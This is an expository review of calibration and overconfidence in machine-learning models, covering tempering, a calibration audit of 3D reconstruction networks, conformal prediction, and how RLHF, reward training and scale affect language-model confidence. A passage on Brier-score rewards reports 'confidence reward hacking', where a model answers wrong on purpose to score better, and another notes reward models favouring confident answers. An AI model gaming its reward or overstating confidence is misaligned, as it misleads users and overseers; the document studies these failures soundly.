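A generative model can also be too uncertain, and tempering then has to sharpen it. In *Simulation-Based Inference for Direction Reconstruction of Ultra-High-Energy Cosmic Rays*, Macias, Mason and colleagues (2025) estimate a cosmic ray's direction from the times when its radio pulse reaches a field of antennas. A normalizing flow outputs a density over all possible directions. At first, the cones that should have contained the true direction 68% of the time had a median half-angle of about 1.5°, far wider than the actual errors.

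The remedy was to replace the density $p(\theta|x)$ of a direction $\theta$ with

$$p_T(\theta|x) \propto p(\theta|x)^{1/T}$$

They chose $T = 0.90$ using a small held-out calibration set of simulated events. On 1,560 other simulated events, the 68% cones contained the true direction 71% of the time (± 2 points) and had a median half-angle of 0.38°.

The temperature can't account for most of that narrowing. Tempering a Gaussian multiplies its variance by $T$, so a temperature of 0.90 narrows it by about 5%, from 1.5° to 1.42°. Narrowing it to 0.38° would take a temperature of about 0.06. Unless the original densities were very far from Gaussian, something else must have changed between the two measurements, such as how the flow was trained.

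The 71% figure is good evidence that the final model is calibrated on simulated events. Macias and colleagues say that this calibration carries over to real events only if the simulator matches nature. Their simulation includes random errors in the antennas' clocks but not, for example, hardware delays that vary with frequency. Such delays could shift the estimated directions, and a temperature can't correct that because it changes only the width of a cone.

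People who generate text or images often sample at a temperature below 1 to sharpen the distribution, which makes the samples more typical but less varied. Suppose a weather generator produces 90% dry days and 10% storms. At $T = 0.5$ the probabilities are in the ratio $0.9^2 : 0.1^2$, so storms make up 1.2% of the samples.

The effect on heavy tails is even stronger. If flood losses follow $P(X > x) = 1/x^2$ for $x \geq 1$, their density is proportional to $x^{-3}$. At $T = 0.5$ the density becomes proportional to $x^{-6}$, and the chance of a loss above 100 falls from one in 10,000 to one in 10 billion. Raising the temperature to correct thin tails can also fail. At $T = 3$ the density would be proportional to $1/x$, which isn't a valid distribution because its integral is infinite. A temperature that gives a 68% interval the right width may therefore be badly wrong for rare events.

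Cooling a posterior over a network's weights carries a similar risk, since it shrinks the disagreement that should warn of unfamiliar inputs.

### An audit of 3D reconstruction models

The most detailed evidence on how far a fitted correction carries comes from Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models*. The networks they tested take a set of images and predict, for every pixel, the position of the corresponding point in space and a confidence $C$. The main models aren't generative, but their confidence comes from a loss much like the ones that train a predicted variance. For a pixel with error $e$, the loss is

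$$C\,e - \alpha \log C$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term penalizes confidence where the error is large, and the second rewards confidence everywhere. The slope with respect to $C$ is $e - \alpha/C$, which is zero when $\alpha/C = e$. A perfectly trained network can't know each pixel's error, so $\alpha/C$ should equal the average error of all pixels to which it gives the same confidence.

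Deng and colleagues compared this predicted error with the actual error for seven models on 13 datasets. Confidence ranked the pixels fairly well, with larger errors at less confident pixels. But in the median case, the actual errors were 2.4 times larger than predicted, and the gap was widest where the models were most confident. MASt3R's errors, for example, were about twice the prediction at its least confident pixels and 15 times the prediction at its most confident ones.

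Unfinished training doesn't explain this. When the researchers trained a new confidence output on top of a frozen model, it was well calibrated on the frames it had trained on but overconfident on held-out ones. Another model, St4RTrack, had errors 0.98 times their predicted size on its training scenes and 6.05 times on new scenes from the same datasets. A model can therefore reach the optimum of its loss and still be overconfident on scenes similar to its training data.

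Measuring the spread of several generated answers didn't solve the problem either. Marigold, a depth estimator adapted from a diffusion image generator, was overconfident on all 13 datasets when its uncertainty was estimated from the disagreement among ten samples. Its 90% intervals contained the true depth for only 17% to 41% of pixels.

The correction that worked best replaces the predicted error $\hat\sigma$ with

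$$\hat\sigma' = e^{c}\,\hat\sigma^{\,b}$$

and fits the two constants $b$ and $c$ for each pair of model and dataset. Suppose a model predicts errors of 1 cm and 16 cm where the actual errors average 4 cm and 16 cm. Multiplying both predictions by one number can't fix this, but with $b = 0.5$ and $e^c = 4$ the corrected predictions are 4 cm and 16 cm. Because $b$ is positive, the ranking of the pixels stays the same.

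The researchers fitted each correction on half of a dataset's scenes and tested it on the other half, except for the correction in the last row, which uses the true errors of the scenes it is tested on. All figures are medians over combinations of model, dataset and output.

| Correction | Factor between actual and predicted error | Coverage of 90% intervals | Scenes with coverage within 5 points of 90% |
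|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.41 | 57.0% | 0% |
| One constant per dataset | 1.14 | 89.8% | 26% |
| Two constants per dataset | 1.11 | 90.5% | 33% |
| One constant per scene, from its true errors | 1.00 | 91.4% | 87% |

Two constants almost completely correct the intervals' average coverage over a dataset, but coverage in two thirds of the individual scenes is still off by more than five percentage points. These errors cancel in the average because the intervals contain too many of the true points in some scenes and too few in others. An average over many buildings doesn't help someone who uses such a model to guide a robot through one building.

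Part of the benefit carries over to new datasets. With constants taken from the other twelve datasets, the median factor was 1.35, and the correction improved 74% of the cases. This median is considerably worse than the 1.11 reached with labelled scenes from the same dataset, but much better than 2.41.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction guarantees how often its intervals contain the true value, without fitting a calibration curve. To build 90% intervals from 999 held-out examples, one computes the model's absolute error on each and uses the 900th smallest as the half-width of every future interval. If the new example is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every order of the 1,000 examples is equally probable, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 90% probability of being among the 900 smallest. This holds for any model, however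 badly calibrated, because larger errors produce wider intervals. Dividing each error by the model's predicted error before ranking them lets the width vary between inputs.

Exchangeability is a slightly weaker assumption than independent draws from one distribution, but unfamiliar inputs violate both. Suppose the errors are Gaussian and twice as large on new data as on the held-out examples. The interval that contained 90% of the held-out outcomes will contain only 59% of the new ones, and nothing in the procedure will reveal the drop.

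The guarantee also requires many held-out examples for extremes. An interval meant to fail only once in 10,000 cases needs at least 9,999. With fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of examples, and the argument supports only an infinitely wide interval.

The effective amount of calibration data is closer to the number of scenes than the number of pixels. Millions of pixels from a few scenes share a camera, a range of depths and a scale, so they aren't exchangeable with pixels from a new scene. Deng and colleagues tried four published refinements that give more weight to calibration frames with a similar distribution of pixel confidence to the new frame. In the median case, none increased the share of scenes with accurate coverage. Each improved between 15% and 36% of the cases and harmed about as many. The weights would need to match scenes with similar errors, but scenes with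 similar patterns of confidence can have very different errors.

Reweighting can work for the simplest kind of shift, in which only the mix of inputs changes. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) sets out two conditions for this. Labels must depend on inputs in the same way as before, and every kind of input that occurs in use must also occur in the calibration data. If cloudy images make up 10% of the calibration set and 50% of the images in use, one can count each cloudy image five times and each clear one 0.56 times. This is impossible if the calibration set contains no cloudy images, because there are none to reweight.

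### What a correction can promise

A correction computed from a model's confidence alone must treat inputs with the same score alike, even if the model is less accurate on some of them. Suppose a classifier gives images from two hospitals the same scores, but 80% of its labels are right at one hospital and 50% at the other. The correction will report the same confidence for both hospitals, so it must be wrong for at least one. At best, a user can expect it to be right on average over a mix of cases like those in the calibration data.

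A few labelled examples from the new source improve calibration considerably. When Deng and colleagues refitted their two constants on some scenes from the target dataset, the typical error was 1.06 to 1.18 times its predicted size for each of the seven models. Refitting is probably the most dependable remedy for an organisation that can collect such labels, though it has to collect new ones and refit whenever conditions change.

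Without new labels, a correction would need some other signal that tracks the size of the errors, and Deng and colleagues found hints of one. For MASt3R, there was a gap in scene-level coverage between an ordinary correction and one that used each scene's true errors. Dividing each predicted error by the model's estimate of the frame's overall scale closed about half of that gap. In a smaller test, a linear model on the networks' internal features moved the slope between predicted and actual error most of the way to the correct value in six of nine cases. The networks therefore appear to contain some information about their errors that the reported confidence leaves out.

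For a convincing demonstration, researchers would have to fit a correction on familiar data only, apply it without changing it to dozens of unfamiliar sources, such as new hospitals, cameras or climates, and report coverage separately for each. If the 90% intervals contained the truth between 85% and 95% of the time at nearly all of these sources, corrections fitted on familiar data would deserve much more trust. Researchers would also have to compare the width of the intervals with those of a correction refitted on labels from each source, because a method could otherwise pass most of the test by making its intervals too wide everywhere.

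## Whether larger models and longer training reduce overconfidence

The evidence suggests that building larger models reduces overconfidence more reliably than training them for longer. Larger models are often better calibrated, especially on altered inputs. However, long training on the same examples tends to raise a model's confidence above its accuracy, and so does most of the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

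### Newer and larger image classifiers

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that larger networks were worse calibrated. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues tested whether this still held for 180 image classifiers from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the larger members of most families were still slightly worse calibrated, though also more accurate. On shifted images, such as blurred photographs or drawings of the same objects, the larger models were better calibrated. The newest families, including the vision transformer, combined high accuracy with good calibration.

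More training data doesn't explain the improvement. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one classifier pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, their expected calibration errors (ECE) were 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. Longer pretraining made the classifiers more accurate but worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture affects calibration more than dataset size or pretraining length does.

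Recent classifiers are often underconfident on familiar images, which can hide a loss of accuracy on distorted ones. But the newest families also stayed better calibrated after temperature scaling removed any general underconfidence, so underconfidence can't be the full explanation. A bigger limitation is that every shifted image still showed an object from one of ImageNet's classes, so the study doesn't show that a large classifier would be less confident about an object outside those classes.

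### Why confidence keeps rising late in training

The usual training loss for a classifier is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. This loss never reaches zero, so training can keep lowering it by making the scores larger, even after the classifier labels every training example correctly.

Suppose a two-class classifier gets all its training examples right and 90% of its test examples, and its higher score always exceeds the other by 3. Its confidence is then 95%. If further training doubles the gap to 6, confidence rises to 99.8% and the training loss falls from 0.049 to 0.002. The ECE falls from 0.05 to 0.002 on the training data, because accuracy there is 100%, but rises from 0.05 to 0.10 on the test data, where accuracy stays at 90%.

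Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, observed this split in small networks trained on CIFAR-10. Training ECE rose, peaked and then fell, while test ECE sometimes worsened as training continued. With the Muon optimizer, which produces unusually large leads, training ECE fell almost to zero but test ECE stayed high. The curvature of the loss, a measure of how sharply the loss changes when the weights move, closely followed training ECE with all five optimizers. Its correlation with test ECE was 0.96 or more for three of them, but 0.15 for AdamW and −0.10 for Muon, so low curvature does not reliably indicate good calibration on new data.

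*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs barely improved in test accuracy after epoch 60, but its calibration error on held-out images was lowest around that point and then rose. Fine-tuning the language model Llama3-8B on school science questions produced the same pattern. Examples that the model had been unsure about early in training ended up with nearly as much confidence as the easy ones.

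Their remedy keeps a frozen copy of the early model and penalizes the final model for moving away from it:

$$\text{loss} = \text{usual loss} + \alpha\,D_{KL}(p_{early}\,\|\,p) + \beta\,D_{KL}(q_{early}\,\|\,p)$$

Here $p$ is the current prediction, $p_{early}$ is the early model's prediction, and $q_{early}$ is a prediction based on how close the example's early features are to each class's centre. This cut the ECE from 3.4% to 0.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 17.2% to 3.6% on the harder science questions. With an anchor from late in training, the ECE fell only to 2.1% and 9.7%.

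Part of the benefit carried over to new material. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on easy science questions and tested it on common-sense questions, the remedy cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 25.4% to 12.5%. About half of the error remained, even though every question still had a short list of possible answers.

### Pretrained language models

A language model's first and longest stage of training, pretraining, rewards accurate probabilities directly. If 70% of the texts that begin a certain way continue with one word and 30% with another, a model that gives the first word probability $q$ has an average loss of

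$$-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$$

Suppose a continuation follows a given context 70% of the time, and a model assigns it probability $q$. The expected log loss, $-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$, is lowest at $q = 0.7$, where it equals 0.61. At $q = 0.95$ it is 0.93. The loss therefore penalizes overconfidence about what people write, but not about whether it is true. If nine in ten texts repeat a myth, the model minimizes its expected loss by giving the myth a probability of 90%.

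In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. When the models chose among lettered options, calibration improved with size, and the largest models were well calibrated. But replacing an option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration significantly worse.

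*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that model size had almost no effect on calibration measured over the meanings of a model's answers. Even pretrained models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. The two results may be compatible, since a small model could have more trouble with lettered options than with answering in its own words.

An early comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 also encouraged the view that scale would reduce overconfidence. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that medical exam answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5. But the two models differ in more than size, so this is weak evidence about the effect of size.

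### What post-training does to calibration

After pretraining, developers train the model further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 documented that this stage damaged calibration, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the effect in six pairs of open-weight models, each a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version. The study used MMLU, which contains multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and took the probability the model gave each answer letter as its confidence in that answer. The table gives the ECE.

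| Model | Pretrained | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but made calibration worse in every case. Model size made little consistent difference to calibration before tuning, but after tuning, the larger model in each family was clearly better calibrated than the smaller one. It was still worse calibrated than either pretrained model in its family.

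One cause of overconfidence is the reward model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train this second network to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the network scores highly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are right. Training on these scores teaches the language model to sound confident.

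The loss function also affects calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compares three versions of Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and one fine-tuned on example conversations, both trained with the ordinary next-word loss, were better calibrated than a third that had also gone through direct preference optimization. That method raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, but it doesn't reward matching probabilities to observed frequencies.

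Post-training sometimes improves calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found that, for models that take both images and text, fine-tuning improved calibration on more datasets than it worsened. When post-training harms calibration, some of the harm is easy to correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that applying a single temperature made their RLHF-trained models fairly well calibrated on several tests.

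Tests that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer add to the pressure. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always beats abstaining. Kalai and colleagues, whose argument Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) build on in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, propose giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a threshold announced in advance. With probability $p$ of being right, answering earns

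$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

on average, which is positive only if $p > t$. At $t = 0.75$ a mistake costs 3 points, so someone who is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering.

### Rewards for right answers

Developers now train reasoning models largely on problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the successful ones more probable. This favours overconfidence because the reward depends only on how often the model is right. Suppose that, on the available evidence, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. A model that gives each answer with those probabilities is right $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time, while one that always gives A is right 60% of the time. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1.

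Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B in this way on mathematics problems. Its average confidence, computed from the probabilities of its words, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. They conclude that the training makes overconfidence worse, but their figures don't clearly show this. Accuracy on those problems rose by 15 percentage points, more than confidence did. Averaged over five sets of problems, the ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. Only a measure restricted to overconfident predictions rose, from 0.312 to 0.362, and both values are higher than the corresponding ECE, which should be impossible under the formula given for the measure.

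There is stronger evidence that the model's confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC for this task fell from 79.6% to 74.9%, and from 60.9% to 53.2% when the model stated its confidence in words.

### Confidence in a model's own answers

The chat format itself also affects confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed a possible answer in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. They did this for all four options of each question, so the model had not chosen most of the answers attributed to it. The two conditions differed only in who appeared to have given the answer.

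Confidence was higher for answers in the model's turn than in the user's turn, whichever way it was elicited. Averaged over the six tuned models, the difference was 15.8 percentage points for the probability of the word "true", 18.1 for a stated percentage and 26.8 for a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, a commercial model, the differences were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. Flattery would have the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers.

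One proposed remedy is to move the model's answer into the user's turn before asking for its confidence. This needs no retraining and reduced the ECE considerably, but it works partly by lowering confidence across the board. Confidences in four mutually exclusive options should sum to 100%, but the sums averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers were presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's. When confidences are this inflated, almost anything that lowers them will improve calibration, whether or not it helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

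### Asking for a stated confidence

The probability of a written answer depends on its wording, so a correct answer with many possible phrasings can have a low probability. An alternative is to ask the model how sure it is. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested this with two model families on 100 trivia questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 95.6% and 93.7%, compared with only 76.5% and 79.0% for checking whether three further samples agreed with the answer. All three samples agreed with four of one model's nine wrong answers and two of the other's eight.

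These percentages are rough because there were so few errors. Rewording the request also moved the stated confidence by 4 to 8 points on average. Good ranking doesn't imply good calibration. In the MMLU tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the percentages stated by the six tuned models had an ECE between 0.41 and 0.71 in the chat format.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can instead learn to state accurate confidence, provided that the reward makes honesty pay. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence $c_i$ and the result $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

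$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Damani and colleagues proposed subtracting this squared gap from the usual reward of 1 for a right answer. A right answer then earns $1-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one $-c^2$. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\left[1-(1-c)^2\right] - (1-p)c^2 = 2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The last form shows that the expected reward is highest when $c = p$. A model that is right 70% of the time receives an average reward of 0.49 if it states 70% confidence, but only 0.40 if it states 100%. When $c = p$, the expected reward equals $p^2$, so it also rises with the model's accuracy.

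If the penalty were the plain gap $|c-y|$ instead of its square, the model in this example would learn to overstate its confidence, because its average penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

The reward also needs a bonus for right answers, because with the Brier penalty alone the model would do better by failing on purpose. An honest attempt with $p = 0.5$ would score −0.25 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would score 0. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and found it in training on ordinary datasets. They prove that adding the bonus prevents this only if the Brier penalty's weight is no larger than the bonus's. With a penalty weight twice that of the bonus, for example, an honest attempt with $p = 0.25$ scores −0.125 on average, still less than deliberate failure.

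Ma and colleagues argue that using a single reward for accuracy and calibration still slows learning, because when a model is overconfident, the weight changes that raise accuracy conflict with those that lower confidence. Their method applies the accuracy reward only to the solution and the calibration reward only to the stated confidence. It reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for the combined reward of Damani and colleagues. Ma and colleagues' calibration reward does use the plain gap, but it measures the gap from a target based partly on the share of all attempts at the problem that succeeded. If six of eight attempts succeed, that part of the target is 0.75 for every attempt, so stating 100% no longer earns the highest reward.

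Reinforcement learning also strengthens only behaviour that the model already shows. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that training can reward only the confidence values that the current model produces. If the model gives 95% on every attempt, training cannot reinforce an answer of 60%.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

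*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning. The model has seen only the question before it reasons, so a fair target for the first estimate is the share of its attempts at that question that succeed. The target for the second is whether the answer it gave is right. Both rewards use the squared difference between the stated confidence and the target. Training starts with only the reward for the first estimate, because otherwise those estimates collapse to a handful of values and never recover.

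The researchers trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They then tested the final confidence on new problems of the same kind and on three quite different question sets: GPQA (hard science), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (obscure facts). The table gives the ECE.

| Model | Test questions | Before this training | Reward for right answers only | Brier reward, one confidence | CALIBER |
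|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Mathematics | 0.208 | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 |
| 7 billion | GPQA | 0.419 | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 |
| 7 billion | TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 |
| 7 billion | SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 |
| 30 billion | Mathematics | 0.137 | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| 30 billion | GPQA | 0.248 | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| 30 billion | TriviaQA | 0.298 | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
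| 30 billion | SimpleQA | 0.887 | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

Rewarding only right answers barely changed the smaller model's calibration on mathematics but raised its ECE on GPQA by 0.19. This is clearer evidence of harm than the Qwen3 experiment provides, and most of the harm is on questions unlike those in training. Greater size didn't protect against it, as the larger model was worse calibrated than the smaller one on TriviaQA and SimpleQA both before and after this training, although their different architectures make this a loose comparison.

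CALIBER transferred surprisingly well to GPQA and TriviaQA, even though it trained only on mathematics. Its results are much weaker on SimpleQA, where both models answer about 5% of questions correctly. An ECE of 0.296 there is compatible with an average confidence of nearly 35%.

The ECE also makes the smaller model's confidence on GPQA look more useful than it is. The model was right 38.2% of the time, and its Brier score was 0.246. Stating 38.2% confidence on every question would have given a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.236. The larger model scored 0.205, better than the 0.244 it would have got by always stating its own average accuracy.

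Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets, using the success rate for the later confidence and the single result for the earlier one. On the familiar mathematics questions, the smaller model was about equally well calibrated either way, with ECEs of 0.024 and 0.028, so those questions alone would not have shown which version to prefer. On SimpleQA, the swapped version had an ECE of 0.529, compared with 0.296 for the original.

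### What trained confidence tracks on unfamiliar questions

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict whether it could answer a trivia question. When the model was given mathematics and coding problems instead, its predictions still helped to separate those it could solve from those it couldn't, but they were poorly calibrated.

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would put on the correct option. They read this prediction from the network's internal activity, not from its words. Its correlation with true accuracy on held-out topics averaged 0.73, while the stated confidence of models without this training had a correlation of 0.04.

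The researchers then compared the trained confidence with a second quantity, output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's answers are:

$$1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the $M$ options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. A model that puts 97% on a wrong option out of four and 1% on each of the others has a consistency of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.01.

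Across 38,581 test questions, the farther a question was from the training data, the more closely a model's confidence matched its consistency (how reliably it chose the same answer) instead of its accuracy. When one model trained on arithmetic was tested on similar arithmetic, its confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. For the same kind of model tested on medical questions from specialties absent from its training set, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.94. That model was therefore highly confident about many questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong option. Models trained on arithmetic also had confidence that followed consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on science or medicine.

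Longer training didn't remove this limit. The models learned early on to match their confidence to the consistency of their answers, and that skill carried over to other subjects. They learned to match it to accuracy later, and only for questions close to the training data. Consistency is still useful, because a model that gives different answers to the same question is often wrong. But it can't reveal an error the model makes every time, such as the unanimous wrong answers on trivia questions.

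These experiments used small models that answered without written reasoning. A large reasoning model might do better, for instance if working through a problem exposed a contradiction. But in CALIBER's tests on unfamiliar questions, reasoning changed the smaller model's confidence only modestly, raising it by an average of 5 percentage points for right answers and lowering it by 3.6 for wrong ones.

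### The strongest models

There is little evidence on the most capable models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All the reports gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none included calibration. Apart from the test of GPT-5.2, the controlled comparisons of language models described here only cover models with up to 70 billion parameters. The GPT-5.2 test measured the effect of who appears to give an answer, not the effect of model size.

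Developers could fill this gap with little work for questions with checkable answers. They already mark each benchmark answer right or wrong, so they would only have to record the model's confidence too. Reporting results separately for subjects far from the training data would be harder, because outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on.
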